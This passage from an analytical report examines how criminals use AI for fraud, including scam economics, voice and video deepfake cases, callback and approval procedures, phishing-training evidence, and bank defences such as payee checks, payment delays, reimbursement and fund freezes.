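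The limit isn't fixed, because criminals can now buy laundering as a service. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports an estimate by Chainalysis, a company that traces cryptocurrency payments, that criminals laundered more than $82 billion in cryptocurrency in 2025, $16.1 billion of it through Chinese-language networks. These networks had grown from a handful of active wallets to nearly 1,800 within a few years. The total covers crimes of every kind, so it doesn't show how much fraudsters pay for laundering.

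### Do AI-linked scams earn 4.5 times as much?

Chainalysis also estimated that cryptocurrency scams with links to AI vendors took $3.2 million per operation, compared with $719,000 for other scams. Infosecurity Magazine's *Impersonation Fraud Drives Record $17bn in Crypto Losses* correctly describes this 4.5-fold difference as one of revenue. Interpol's claim that AI-enhanced fraud is 4.5 times as profitable may come from the same data, in which case it mistakes revenue for profit. In the model, Chainalysis's figures correspond to total payments and exclude c, h and the cost of laundering.

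The comparison also depends on how Chainalysis identified the AI users. According to Investment Executive, a Canadian financial newspaper, Chainalysis looked for known scammers who had bought AI tools through blockchain payments. Large operations can better afford such tools and have more staff to use them. A scammer who uses a free chatbot, or pays for one by card, is counted in the group without AI.

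This selection could produce the whole difference. Suppose that large operations take $5 million and small ones $400,000, and that AI adds nothing to either. If 60% of the AI-linked operations are large, compared with 7% of the others, the averages are about $3.2 million for AI-linked operations and $720,000 for the rest. These shares are invented, but they show that the published averages could arise even if AI had no effect.

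The Next Web's *Crypto impersonation scams grew 1,400% as AI supercharged fraud* also reports that AI-linked operations received 35.1 transfers a day, compared with 3.89 for the others. It concludes that the AI-linked operations reached more people and persuaded more of them. It is plausible that they reached more people, and cheaper conversations might explain why they received nine times as many transfers, but so might having nine times as many workers. The number of transfers also doesn't show how many people an operation contacted, so nobody can calculate r or s from it.

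Other Chainalysis figures don't fit the simple idea that AI spreads fraud across many small payments. The average scam payment rose from $782 in 2024 to $2,764 in 2025, according to a Chainalysis estimate published by Asia Times. Total receipts rose from $12 billion to at least $14 billion over the same period, and Chainalysis expected the 2025 total to exceed $17 billion eventually. If the averages and totals cover the same payments, the number of payments fell by 60% or more.

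A fairer test would follow the same operations before and after they bought AI tools and compare them with operations of similar size that bought none. Until someone publishes such a test, the 4.5-fold figure is mainly evidence that successful scammers buy AI tools.

### Is forced labour still cheaper than a model?

Insiders told Gressel and colleagues that trafficked workers cost the compounds less than access to a language model. As a rough test, if a worker costs a compound an assumed $20 a day in food, guards and rent, and chats with 100 people, each conversation costs 20 cents a day.

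In the experiment by Czybik and colleagues, the final step of writing 4,010 emails took about 11 hours on a graphics processor that they priced at $2 an hour, or about half a cent per email. At that rate, sending one victim twenty messages a day would cost about 11 cents. The cost could be higher in practice, because the model has to process more text in a long chat than in a short profile, and a small model may not persuade people well. But even at those prices, generating the text wasn't obviously more expensive than forced labour.

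Prices have since fallen quickly. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, estimate for the research group Epoch AI that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls 13-fold a year. In one of their examples, the cost of answering a science question at a fixed level of accuracy fell 750-fold, from 30 cents to 0.04 cents, in under 18 months, which is far faster than their average. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found a slower decline of five- to tenfold a year for frontier models.

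Some of the insiders may have spoken in mid-2025. By December 2026, the price of a model would have fallen by a factor of about 11 if it declined fivefold a year, or about 47 if it declined 13-fold a year. Labour would still be cheaper only if a model had cost at least that many times as much as a worker when the insiders compared them.

The price of reaching a given benchmark score is an imperfect guide to the cost of running a romance scam. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) uses five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill, and none of them tests whether a stranger will trust the model for a week. A gang also needs phones, messaging accounts and people who can repair the system when a platform blocks it, and cheaper text doesn't lower those costs.

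So the price of text alone probably no longer explains why gangs keep their workers. The gangs may be avoiding the cost of changing a working business, or they may doubt that software would persuade as many victims. A worker with a chatbot already provides much of the benefit of automation, and the *Scam Empire* example shows that a small loss of persuasiveness can cancel a large saving on labour.

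### Mass fraud and single large payments

The five capabilities score very differently on the four tests in the table.

| Capability | Saving per successful deception | Largest sum in a reported case | Strength of evidence | Could people already do it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent writing and translation | Probably small for a criminal who knows the language, larger for one who doesn't | No separate figure | No measurable gain in clicks from model-written text; interviews about translation | Yes, and older translation software could do part of it |
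| Automatic personalisation | About $0.80 to $20 per click compared with research by hand, if a human email costs up to $5 | No separate figure | A large randomised field experiment, but only on clicks | Yes, with more clicks per email but slowly |
| Voice cloning | Unknown | About €95 million at Fideuram | Mostly second-hand accounts | Sometimes, with a good mimic |
| Synthetic video | Unknown | About US$25.6 million at Arup | Police findings in a few cases | Hardly, if the victim knows the face |
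| Automated conversation | Potentially most of the cost of handling replies | No confirmed loss | Role-play, a survey and a small messaging trial | Yes, for wages |

Automated conversation could save the most in mass fraud, because talking to people who reply is usually the largest cost that AI can reduce. Heiding and colleagues similarly see the economics of automation, not superhuman persuasion, as the main present risk in telephone scams. But scam compounds still use language models mostly to help workers, and the evidence is much stronger for personalisation. For now, personalising the first message is the best-supported saving in mass fraud, while drafting and translating replies probably saves more labour in long conversations.

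For a single large payment, the cost of labour matters much less than the chance of success. Suppose a gang spends $50,000 preparing to deceive one company and would keep $10 million if it succeeded. Halving the preparation cost saves $25,000, but raising the chance of success by one percentage point is worth $100,000. The most important capability is therefore overcoming the victim's doubts.

That favours voice cloning and synthetic video. The evidence is clearer for synthetic video, which overcame the Arup employee's early doubts. Voice cloning is probably useful in more frauds, because it works in ordinary phone calls and fake video meetings usually need it too. No experiment has measured how much either raises the chance of a large payment.

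Rimasauskas and the impersonators who deceived Maire Tecnimont's subsidiary stole very large sums without cloned voices or faces, so the main benefit of cloning to fraudsters may be a wider choice of targets.

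## Return calls, personal questions and second approvals

Fraudsters use cloned voices and synthetic faces to overcome the doubts of someone who can pay, so much depends on how that person checks requests. Failed attempts against Ferrari and the advertising group WPP in 2024 became well known, but only accounts of the Ferrari attempt describe what stopped the criminals.

### The attempts on Ferrari and WPP

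One Tuesday in July 2024, a Ferrari executive received WhatsApp messages about a big acquisition from someone posing as the chief executive, Benedetto Vigna. The messages came from an unfamiliar number and told him to be ready to sign a non-disclosure agreement. According to Lepido (2024), in *Ferrari exec foils deepfake attempt by asking the scammer a question*, the voice on the phone call that followed had Vigna's southern Italian accent, and the caller said he was using another phone because the matter was confidential. The caller asked for a currency hedge for a deal that might run into difficulties over China.

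The executive was already suspicious when he noticed that the caller's intonation sounded slightly mechanical. He apologised, said he needed to identify the caller, and asked which book Vigna had recommended to him a few days earlier. The call then ended abruptly.

Bloomberg saw the messages, but the account of the call comes from unnamed people, and Ferrari declined to comment. The executive asked the book question, which is usually credited with saving the company, only because the strange number, the request and the voice had already bothered him. A more trusting colleague might never have thought to ask it.

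Criminals targeting WPP opened a WhatsApp account with a public photograph of its chief executive, Mark Read, and used it to arrange a Microsoft Teams meeting with another senior executive. TechInformed, citing an email from Read to the firm's leadership, reports that they combined a clone of his voice with YouTube footage and also posed as him in the meeting's chat window. The chat let them reply to the executive, which they couldn't do with the footage. They asked the executive to set up a new business, hoping to get money and personal details. Read wrote that the attempt failed, but the passages TechInformed quotes don't explain why.

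Neither story involves a callback. In other cases the victim contacted the real person, but too late. The Arup employee checked with head office only after 15 transfers, and the man who attended a meeting with a fake prime minister of Singapore had sent at least S$4.9 million before he contacted the real Secretary to the Cabinet. Contact exposed the fraud in both cases, which suggests that it would have worked earlier too. Sharon Brightwell in Florida avoided a second payment, of $30,000, because a friend phoned with Brightwell's real daughter on the line. This was close to a callback, except that the friend placed the call.

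### Three conditions for a sound callback

A callback is sound if it meets three conditions:

1. The payer starts the call.
2. The payer uses a number held before the request arrived, which the person making the request did not supply and could not have changed.
3. The person who answers has authority over the payment and knows about it first-hand.

An incoming call from the supposed sender fails the first condition, even if the voice is familiar. At Fideuram, the criminals made the call, supposedly from a lawyer, that reassured the chairman.

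An employee who calls to verify a request may still reach the fraudsters if the number comes from the request itself. *Deepfakes Don't Wire Money* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes the indictment in the alleged $129 million fraud against companies around the world. In that case, the criminals sent employees a non-disclosure agreement and the name of an outside lawyer to call. An employee who called as instructed would have reached a member of the gang. The gang generally used the names of real lawyers at large firms, so looking up the name online would have seemed to confirm the story. Calling the firm's main switchboard would probably have exposed the fraud, because the real lawyer knew nothing about the deal.

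The payer has no number on file for a new contact like this lawyer. A switchboard number from an independent directory is the best substitute, but it is less reliable than a number already on file because criminals can also build a website for a firm that doesn't exist.

The number on file can also come from a fraudster. Suppose that in March a fraudster, writing as a supplier, tells the accounts department that the supplier's telephone number has changed. In May he sends new bank details. A careful clerk calls the number on file and reaches the fraudster, even though the number is older than the request. The company therefore has to confirm every change of contact details through the old ones, before anyone uses the new ones to check a payment.

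Criminals can also divert a genuine number, for example by getting the phone company to move it to another SIM card. A clerk who dials the correct number may then notice nothing wrong. She usually can't see the warning signs that NIST lists, so for a large payment she would do better to call a second person she knows at the same company, on another line.

A check can fail when suspects control how the checker reaches the person, as happened in a case involving a telecommunications company. The US Department of Justice alleges that senior staff at an American subsidiary kept collecting the salary of an employee who had left in 2020. When the human resources department in Malaysia asked for an exit interview in 2025, the staff allegedly found someone to impersonate the employee. Human resources then asked for a video call, and the impostor allegedly used an AI program to look like the employee.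 The suspects allegedly arranged who took part in both conversations. Calling the former employee on an old private number might have exposed the fraud.

The third condition is easy to overlook. Fideuram's head of finance received his instruction from the real chairman. If he had called the chairman back on a number he had used for years, the chairman would have confirmed the payments in good faith. To expose the fraud, the call had to go to Carlo Messina, Intesa's chief executive, in whose name the request was first made.

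When criminals redirect an invoice payment, the supplier may know about the payment but not the new account. A salesperson asked whether the invoice is genuine will truthfully say yes. The clerk paying the invoice has to reach someone who handles the supplier's payments and ask that person to read out the account number. If the clerk reads it out instead, a busy person may agree without checking.

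### Why people skip the call, and what it costs them

A callback takes a few minutes, but the criminals often design their story to make calling back feel improper. One defendant in the $129 million case allegedly kept a script for his calls as the lawyer. In the script, the lawyer explained that confidentiality was especially important because the company being bought was publicly listed, and he mentioned insider trading. If an employee asked whether any colleague had signed the same agreement, the lawyer was to say that the chief executive had predicted the question and that nobody else had signed yet.

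An employee who hears this may feel that calling anyone would be disloyal. A fixed rule helps because she no longer has to decide whether her boss seems suspicious. If the company requires a callback for every new account, she can say so without accusing anyone. The rule works only if managers accept it even when the caller really is the boss and the delay annoys him.

In 2015 a federal judge in Florida ruled that a truck dealer, Arrow Truck Sales, should bear the loss of $570,000 that it had sent to fraudsters instead of the seller. Arrow had received conflicting payment instructions by email, and the judge said it should have called the seller to find out which were correct. No AI was involved, but the reasoning would apply equally to a well-written email from a language model.

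Such judgments show how much money can be lost when someone skips the call. They don't show how often a call would have stopped the fraud, because they come only from cases where money disappeared and the parties couldn't agree who should pay.

### Personal questions and family passwords

A cloned voice copies how someone sounds but not what they remember. Asking about a recent private conversation therefore tests the caller's memory, which recognizing a voice does not, and the person who answers can ask immediately, without looking up a phone number.

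Suppose a request is equally likely to be genuine or fraudulent. The real person answers the question correctly eight times in ten, because people forget, and an impostor guesses correctly one time in fifty. A correct answer then raises the chance that the request is genuine from 50% to 98%. Under similar assumptions, recognising a voice that criminals might have cloned raised it only to 56%. A wrong answer lowers the chance to 17%, so about one in six people who fail would be the real boss, who had forgotten the answer. The payer should therefore call back after a wrong answer instead of simply refusing.

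The calculation changes if the impostor knows the answer. Criminals who have taken over a mailbox can read which books its owner recommended by email. If that lets them answer correctly as often as the real person would, a correct answer leaves the chance of an impostor at 50%. The best questions are about something the two people recently discussed face to face and neither wrote down. A pet's name or a child's school is a poor choice because it may be on social media.

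A personal question also has to be asked on a line the criminals may control, which gives them a chance to avoid answering. A fake chief executive can say he has no time for games. Hanging up and calling the real executive's known number avoids this problem.

A family password is a personal question agreed in advance. It saves a frightened parent from inventing a question and doesn't depend on recent events. But relatives can forget a word they have never needed, and a parent may not know whether a sobbing caller is a daughter who has forgotten the word or an impostor who never knew it. The parent can also give the word away, for instance by saying it first to see how the caller reacts, and the family then has to replace it.

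The calls to Brightwell show another weakness of family passwords. The supposed daughter spoke only briefly before a "lawyer" took over, and nobody would expect a lawyer to know the password. A parent has to ask for it before the handover, at the most upsetting moment of the call. Calling the daughter, or someone likely to be with her, still works after the handover.

Companies can use passwords in the same way. Sreedharan (2026), in *Deepfake Voice Calls*, recommends requiring a code phrase for payments above a set threshold. Staff agree on the phrase in advance and never create or confirm it during the call. Sreedharan runs a security company and offers no data on how well the phrase works. He also recommends a callback and a second approval, so a leaked phrase would not be enough to release the money.

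### When a second approval adds nothing

Many companies require two people to approve a large payment. How much the second approval helps depends on how that person checks the request. Suppose a clerk misses 30% of fraudulent requests. If an equally skilled colleague examines each request independently, the two together miss 9%, but if the colleague only checks whether the clerk has approved it, they still miss 30%.

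Mississippi Silicon Holdings, an American manufacturer, lost just over $1 million this way in 2017. Three employees authorised payments to a new account after an email that appeared to come from a regular supplier. The company claimed under its computer transfer fraud cover, which applied to transfers made without its knowledge or consent. In 2021 a federal appeals court ruled that this cover did not apply, because the three employees had knowingly approved the payments. The company was left with the $100,000 its policy provided for social engineering fraud.

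A payment in New York in October 2024 suggests that additional approvers can be independent. *Fake CEOs, stolen millions* (Edelson, 2026) reports that an employee of an investment firm authorised a $2.85 million transfer after a message from a fake chief executive and an instruction to contact a fake lawyer. The firm's operations department then stopped the transfer. This is one of the few reported stops in the $129 million case, but Brinsa points out that the indictment gives no reason for it. Someone may have called back to check, noticed that the account was new, or found a mistake in the paperwork. About a month later, a bank in Rhode Island lost about $2.68 million to the same scheme.

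The people in operations had probably never spoken to the impostors, which may have mattered as much as any formal check. A second approver who hears the whole story about the secret deal before looking at the payment also hears the reasons not to ask questions. Companies can avoid this by having one employee confirm the request with the person who supposedly made it and another confirm the receiving account from records the first employee didn't use. Brinsa similarly recommends that someone who wasn't on the call confirm the account.

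### Asking people to spot the fake

A company can teach its staff to recognise artificial voices and faces instead of checking requests through another channel. Experiments on how well people do this are discouraging, although in some of them people do better than chance.

| Study | What people judged | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *Warning* | English and Mandarin speech, with or without hearing examples of fakes first | Detection score of 75.5% with examples, 73.8% without |
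| *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* | Real and artificial speech, before and after brief training | Brain responses changed, but judgements did not improve |
| Bhatti and colleagues | Openings of scam calls by people and by AI | 37.5% correct |
| Ivory and colleagues | Real and AI-generated faces and voices | Better than chance at both |
| *Is this real?* | Real and deepfake pictures of faces | Near chance |

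The score in *Warning* is the probability that listeners would rate a randomly chosen fake as more suspicious than a randomly chosen real recording, so guessing would give 50%. Hearing examples first raised the score by less than two percentage points.

The test in *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a real scam call. Twenty-two people heard 16 clips of 10 to 15 seconds, eight read by human speakers and eight by commercial AI voices, with the same scripts, "uhs" and pauses. Most listeners took six of the AI clips for human and five of the human clips for AI. They treated hesitations and emotion as signs of a real person, but the AI clips contained both. Twenty-two listeners and 16 clips are too few to show that people generally do worse than chance, and the voices did not imitate anyone the listeners knew. Still, the result is a reason not to train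 people to listen for such cues.

Listeners did better in other studies. *Does Cognitive Load Affect Human Accuracy in Detecting Voice-Based Deepfakes?* (2026) reviews earlier experiments, many of which found accuracy between 60% and 80%. One found that training sessions helped, and another that people do better in their native language. *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general* (Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues, 2026) reports that the ability to recognise artificial faces does not carry over to voices. This creates a difficulty for companies that want to put the staff who are best at spotting fakes in charge of payments.

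Even 75% accuracy would be of little use in an accounts department. Suppose staff receive 1,000 calls about payments, five of them from fraudsters using cloned voices, and judge three-quarters of each kind correctly. They would catch about four of the five frauds and wrongly suspect about 250 genuine callers. They would soon learn to ignore their suspicions. A callback rule for calls about new accounts or unusual payments would take less effort and not depend on how good the clones were.

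Verifying important requests seems to be becoming standard advice. *Stop training staff to spot the fake* (Heaton, 2026) reports that the research company Gartner now recommends that employers stop teaching staff to spot fakes and instead make such checks normal.

### What phishing training achieves

Training against phishing emails has much better evidence behind it, though the trials measure clicks, not payments. Ho, Mirian and colleagues ran the most informative trial, reported in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*. Over eight months in 2023, they sent ten different simulated phishing emails to more than 19,500 employees of a Californian healthcare organisation. Employees who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page, except for a randomly chosen control group, who saw only an error message.

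Averaged over the ten emails, about 13.8% of the control group clicked, compared with 12.0% of the groups that received training. The difference is unlikely to be due to chance, but it matters little in practice. If 20 people in a department receive such an email and decide independently, the probability that at least one clicks is about 95% without training and 92% with it.

The choice of email affected whether employees clicked far more than the training did. In the control group, 1.6% clicked on a message about an Outlook password, while 31% clicked on one about a change to the holiday policy. More than half of the training sessions lasted under ten seconds, and employees completed only 24%. Those who finished an interactive lesson were about 19% less likely to click later than those who received one and did not finish it, but people who complete lessons may be more careful anyway.

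*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) followed a workforce for a year and had a more encouraging result. The share of simulated attacks that succeeded fell from 8.5% in January to 2.8% in August, then averaged 4.2% in the last quarter. The researchers attribute the fall to continuous training. But a change in the emails' subject alone could produce a larger fall, as the difference between the password and holiday emails in Ho and colleagues' trial shows. A comparison over time is therefore convincing only alongside a group that received the same emails and no training.

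The study also found that new employees made up less than 10% of the workforce but accounted for about a quarter of the successful attacks. They were therefore at least three times as likely to be deceived as their colleagues. New staff don't yet know how the director writes or which suppliers are real, so a written rule may protect them better than their limited experience can.

Training may even do harm. *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues, 2026) analysed 17 simulated campaigns among 19,341 university employees. People who clicked on one email clicked on the next one 20% of the time, compared with 9% for those who hadn't clicked. Most of that gap reflects lasting differences between employees. After adjusting for them, the researchers estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of the next click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. They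 suggest that a mistake without consequences makes people bolder. Because everyone who clicked was shown a page, the researchers can't separate the effect of the page from that of the click.

The increase largely disappeared when the page explained how to report a suspicious message or discussed the emotions that the email had exploited. Pages that pointed out the clues in the email made the increase slightly larger. Learning to look for clues also helped little in the experiments with voices. Telling people what to do may work better, and for payments that would mean practising the callback.

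According to Ho and colleagues, *Content, Nudges and Incentives* (2024) found that training slightly reduced later clicks, but so did emails that only warned employees of consequences if they failed again. Much of the benefit may therefore come from the reminder rather than the lesson.

### Why published cases can't give a success rate

A company that stops a fraud has little reason to announce it. The Ferrari attempt became public through anonymous sources, the WPP one through an internal email, and the New York one because prosecutors charged the suspects with other thefts. Losses are more likely to become public, through police reports, lawsuits or company accounts.

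Public reports could greatly overstate how often the fraud works. Suppose criminals make 1,000 attempts and employees stop 900 of them. If one in ten losses becomes public but only one in 900 stopped attempts does, newspapers will report ten losses and one stopped attempt. Readers would conclude that the fraud works 91% of the time, when it actually works 10% of the time.

Attempts certainly far outnumber reported cases. In the Gartner survey that Heaton describes, 41% of 297 senior security leaders reported that their organisation had dealt with fake audio in a call to staff at least once within a year, and 36% reported the same for fake video. These organisations were mostly large and counted only the incidents they had recognised. Heaton does not say how many incidents led to a payment or which check stopped the rest. Prosecutors in the $129 million case have not published how many of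 the targeted employees called back.

Insurers could supply part of the answer, because their claims files often record whether the customer verified the new account. But a claim exists only if the money was lost, so an insurer would also need to know how many fraudulent requests its customers received and stopped. Companies could record this by logging every request to pay a new account or make an urgent transfer, and the checks staff made, before anyone knows whether the request is genuine. The log would also show how often a callback delays a legitimate payment and how often staff skip the callback under pressure.

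A randomised trial would be better still. A large employer could assign some offices to a strict callback rule and others to their usual procedure. It could send every office simulated payment requests and cancel any transfer before it reaches the bank. If 10% of employees normally paid and the rule reduced that to 5%, the trial would need about 435 employees in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference, and somewhat more if colleagues in the same office tend to act alike.

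## Payee checks, payment delays, recovery and voice recognition at banks

A callback protects a payer only if she makes it. Once a criminal has fully convinced her, only the banks can still stop the money. They can compare the name she typed with the name on the receiving account, hold a payment that looks suspicious, or freeze the money after it arrives. None of these measures requires anyone to judge a voice, but banks also use voice and face recognition, mostly to decide who may open or access an account.

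### What a payee name check compares

In Verification of Payee, the EU's version of the payee name check, the payer enters a name and account number, and her bank sends both to the bank that holds the account. That bank compares the name with its records and reports a match, a close match or no match. According to the Euro Banking Association's *Key Challenges for VOP Matching Checks* (2025), the payer's bank must show her the name on the account after a close match, such as a misspelt surname, and if there is no match, it must warn her that the money might go to an account the intended payee doesn't hold. She can still approve the payment.

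A name check helps only if the payer knows who should receive the money. When criminals redirect an invoice, the clerk types the real supplier's name and the receiving bank finds that it doesn't match the account. But the clerk in the garden-furniture example was paying a supplier she had never dealt with. The criminals chose both the name and the account, so they could make the two match. Rimasauskas had registered a company with the same name as his victims' real supplier, so a name check would probably have reported a match for every payment.

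A criminal without an account in a matching name can prepare the victim for the payee check's warning. A victim who believes she is talking to her bank's fraud team may accept its explanation of why the "safe account" is in another name. Payee checks also don't cover many foreign accounts, including those in Hong Kong that received part of Fideuram's money. Fideuram's other payments went to Portugal, which is in the euro area, but the names would have matched if the forged instructions named the companies that really held those accounts.

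### Britain's name check and the fall in redirected payments

Britain's largest banking groups began introducing their version of the payee check, Confirmation of Payee, in 2020. It covered about 90% of transactions in the two main systems for bank transfers, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), a review for the Payment Systems Regulator (PSR). Coverage expanded further in October 2023 and October 2024.

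The best loss data come from the *Annual Fraud Report 2026* by UK Finance, the banks' trade association. It separates frauds that redirect a payment from those in which the money reaches the intended payee, who is a fraudster.

| Type of fraud | Losses in 2020 | Losses in 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redirected invoices | £68.8m | £41.3m | −40% |
| Impersonation of a chief executive | £4.8m | £5.6m | +17% |
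| Impersonation of police or bank staff | £90.9m | £55.5m | −39% |
| Other impersonation | £55.8m | £36.9m | −34% |
| All redirected payments | £220m | £139m | −37% |
| Purchase, investment, romance and advance-fee scams | £201m | £437m | +118% |

This is roughly the pattern one would expect if name checks worked, since a fake investment firm can hold an account in its own name. The timing fits less well, because losses to redirected payments rose to £284 million in 2021, after the largest banks had begun using the check. Criminals posing as police or bank staff took £137 million of that, often by telephone, where they can persuade a victim to ignore a warning. Much of the later fall must have had other causes. UK Finance credits advertising campaigns and warnings during payment.

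Impersonation of a chief executive is the fraud category closest to the Fideuram and Arup cases. British losses in this category more than halved in 2025, to £5.6 million across 197 cases, so cloned voices and synthetic video had not caused a surge in such losses there. But a single fraud the size of Arup's, about £20 million, would have more than quadrupled that total.

British victims' combined losses to redirected invoices and impersonated chief executives were 25% lower in 2025 than in 2022. Over the same years, losses from business email compromise reported to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center rose by almost 13%, and the United States did not require a payee name check. The comparison is only suggestive because the two countries define these frauds differently and have different payment systems.

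### Fourteen warnings in every hundred checks

Banks in the euro area had to offer payee checks by 9 October 2025, and ERPB's *Instant retail payments in euro* (2025) reports that they met the deadline. In Luxembourg, 60% of checks produced a match, 19% a close match and 14% no match, and the other 7% could not be completed, according to ABBL's *Verification of Payee consolidation in Europe and strong adoption in Luxembourg*. Worldline, which sells the matching service, also reports a no-match rate of 14% in *Verification of Payee is now live in the Eurozone*.

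That rate makes the check a poor warning of fraud. Suppose that one payment in 10,000 is redirected and that the check flags every redirected payment. Among 10,000 payments, it would flag one fraud and about 1,400 genuine payments, so a customer who ignored every warning would almost never regret it. Some false warnings come from typing errors and companies that trade under several names. The Euro Banking Association's *Verification of Payee* points out that banks have no common standard for deciding what counts as a match.

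These figures count warnings and don't measure how much fraud was prevented. Natixis CIB's *Verification of Payee* reports that the check had little effect on the number of transfers, but redirected payments are too rare to noticeably change that number. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, counted 57.4 million verifications in the first five months of its service. It cites a public survey as confirmation of the benefits, but a survey can show only that people find the check useful, not how much money it saved.

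### Holding a payment, and a victim who insists

Before 30 October 2024, a British bank that distrusted a payment could warn its customer but generally had to carry out a valid order (Evans and Patel, 2024, *Amendments to the Payment Services Regulations to combat Authorised Push Payment Fraud*). Since then, a bank has been able to delay a payment for up to three more days if it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud by the end of the day after the order, according to *Payment Delay Regulations to take effect on 30 October* (Financial Institutions News, 2024). If a customer orders a payment on Monday, the bank has until the end of Tuesday to form its suspicion and until the end of Friday to decide what to do.

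The power applies only to sterling payments within the United Kingdom. The Financial Conduct Authority's guidance *FG24/6* (2024) also covers delaying incoming payments. These delays are useful because the receiving bank may see signs that the sender's bank can't, such as a new account that suddenly takes in large sums.

Delaying a payment helps only if someone uses the time to intervene. Banks told Frontier Economics that specialist staff often have to talk to customers to "break the spell". Branch staff can also call the police under a scheme called the Banking Protocol. In April 2025, two customers who had already paid a roofing company £16,000 returned to their branch to pay another £15,000 while the roofers waited outside in a van. A member of staff called the police, who arrested the two men in the van. The roofers did not need to impersonate anyone, and the staff noticed the pattern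 of payments, which a cloned voice would not have changed. UK Finance credits the scheme with preventing £58.8 million of losses in 2025 from 12,034 emergency calls, or about £4,900 per call.

Singapore's Protection from Scams Act, in force since July 2025, lets police intervene when victims refuse to believe a warning. Police can order banks to restrict a person's transactions for up to 30 days at a time if they reasonably believe the person is about to send money to a scammer. A mistaken order shuts people out of their own money, so police are supposed to use this power only as a last resort. Reported scam losses in Singapore had already fallen before the Act took effect, from about S$522 million in the first half of 2024 to about S$456 million in the first half of 2025.

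In Britain, the delays began three weeks after banks had to start reimbursing victims, so the national loss figures can't separate the two measures.

### What mandatory reimbursement changed

Since October 2024, British payment firms have had to reimburse most individuals, very small businesses and charities that criminals deceive into making a domestic transfer. The limit is £85,000 per claim, cut from a planned £415,000 after parts of the banking industry raised concerns, according to Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud*. The sending and receiving firms each pay half.

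The receiving firm's half of the reimbursement matters most for prevention. Before the rule, a bank that let criminals open accounts lost little when stolen money arrived in them. The firms with the highest rates of incoming fraud received 25 to 40 times as much, relative to their payments, as those with the lowest. Frontier Economics found that the five firms with the highest rates then cut them by 52% to 94%, while the five with the lowest cut theirs by 23% at most. Firms with unusually bad figures tend to improve anyway, but some also said the rule was the main reason for their investment. After a review led by its chief executive, one firm built new software to detect fraud and hold risky payments, and its losses were about 50% below forecast.

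Frontier Economics estimates that the value of these scams fell by 21% overall, or £73 million a year. But UK Finance reports that losses to all fraud in which the victim authorises the payment rose by 19% in 2025, to £576.4 million. They rose another 22% in the first half of 2026, to £316 million, according to UK Finance figures cited in Business Quarter's *UK payment fraud losses reach £659.5m* (2026).

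Both can be right because they count different things. Frontier Economics counted domestic consumer scams by payment date, and only those that victims reported within six months. UK Finance counts claims by the date the bank closes them, and includes scams against companies and transfers abroad. Victims may take 18 months on average to report an investment scam, so many claims closed in 2025 concern payments made before the rule existed.

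Late reporting is a weaker explanation for the figures on purchase scams, because buyers soon notice that the goods haven't arrived. Losses from purchase scams rose by 20% in 2025 and were £66 million in the first half of 2026. The 21% fall is also weak evidence about romance-baiting, where gangs use language models every day, because victims of long frauds often report them too late to be included. UK Finance made a similar objection when the review came out.

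Some criminals may have moved to payments the rule doesn't cover. Consumers' losses on international transfers rose from £21 million in 2023 to £60 million in 2025. If that whole £39 million increase had moved from domestic transfers, it would cancel more than half of the £73 million fall. Without a comparable group of banks exempt from the rule, nobody can tell how much of the fall the rule caused or how much fraud it displaced.

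Victims are better protected, though the published rates differ widely.

| Losses included | Share returned to victims |
|---|---|
| All authorised payment fraud in 2025, including companies and foreign transfers (UK Finance) | 61% |
| Consumer scams over the main domestic system, in the first year of the rule (Frontier Economics) | 65% |
| Claims that firms accepted as reimbursable, October 2024 to March 2026 (PSR) | 88% |

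The last figure comes from PSR (2026), which also reports that firms rejected only 3% of claims because the customer had been careless. The regulator sees no sign that people take less care now that banks refund victims. Banks say the exception for carelessness is hard to use, so the low rejection rate doesn't prove that customers are careful. A January 2025 survey provides better evidence, because only 24% of consumers knew about the rule, and those who didn't know about it couldn't have been relying on a refund.

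Banks' extra costs of £44 million to £56 million a year are smaller than the estimated fall in fraud. But reimbursement by itself recovers nothing from the criminals and only moves the loss from the victim to two banks. Regulation Tomorrow's *Payment fraud falls by £73m following PSR reimbursement scheme* (2026) reports that the regulator planned a formal consultation for December 2026, after the review found that victims' outcomes still varied.

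### Freezing stolen money

Recovery, which takes money back from the criminals, starts when the victim's bank asks the receiving bank to return the payment. IC3 advises victims to ask their bank immediately for a recall and a "hold harmless" letter, in which their bank promises to cover the receiving bank if it returns money by mistake. IC3 also advises them to file a complaint that includes the account details. Its Recovery Asset Team then uses a procedure called the Financial Fraud Kill Chain to get the money frozen before the criminals move it.

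The published results for 2025 appear to conflict because some cover only transfers within the United States. The first row below gives IC3's domestic figures. The total is from the annual report, as relayed by Security Point Break (2026). The middle row is the total minus the domestic figures, which presumably represents international transfers.

| Transfers | Incidents | Amount at risk | Frozen | Share frozen |
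|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic | 3,574 | $833 million | $507 million | 61% |
| Remainder | 326 | About $327 million | About $172 million | About 53% |
| Total | 3,900 | $1.16 billion | $679 million | 58% |

The remaining cases averaged about $1 million each, compared with $233,000 for domestic ones. The team froze roughly half of the money even in these cross-border cases. The $679 million equals only about 3% of all losses reported to IC3, and frozen money still has to be returned to its owner, so 58% is not a victim's chance of recovery.

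In the first year of the new rule, British firms recovered only 16% of the value of reimbursable claims, and they recovered some money in 28% of cases. These figures cover all reimbursable claims, including purchases that victims didn't question for weeks, whereas the American team probably sees many large transfers that were reported quickly. British transfers also arrive almost instantly, so criminals can move the money sooner.

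To see how much a few hours matter, suppose that a gang moves half of the remaining money out of reach every six hours. A freeze after six hours would save 50% of the money, but a freeze after a full day would save only 6%. Fideuram recovered what it had sent on the day of the alarm but lost most of the earlier payments. A bank that holds a payment before sending it does not have to recover the money if someone discovers the fraud before the hold ends.

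### Recognising a customer by voice or face

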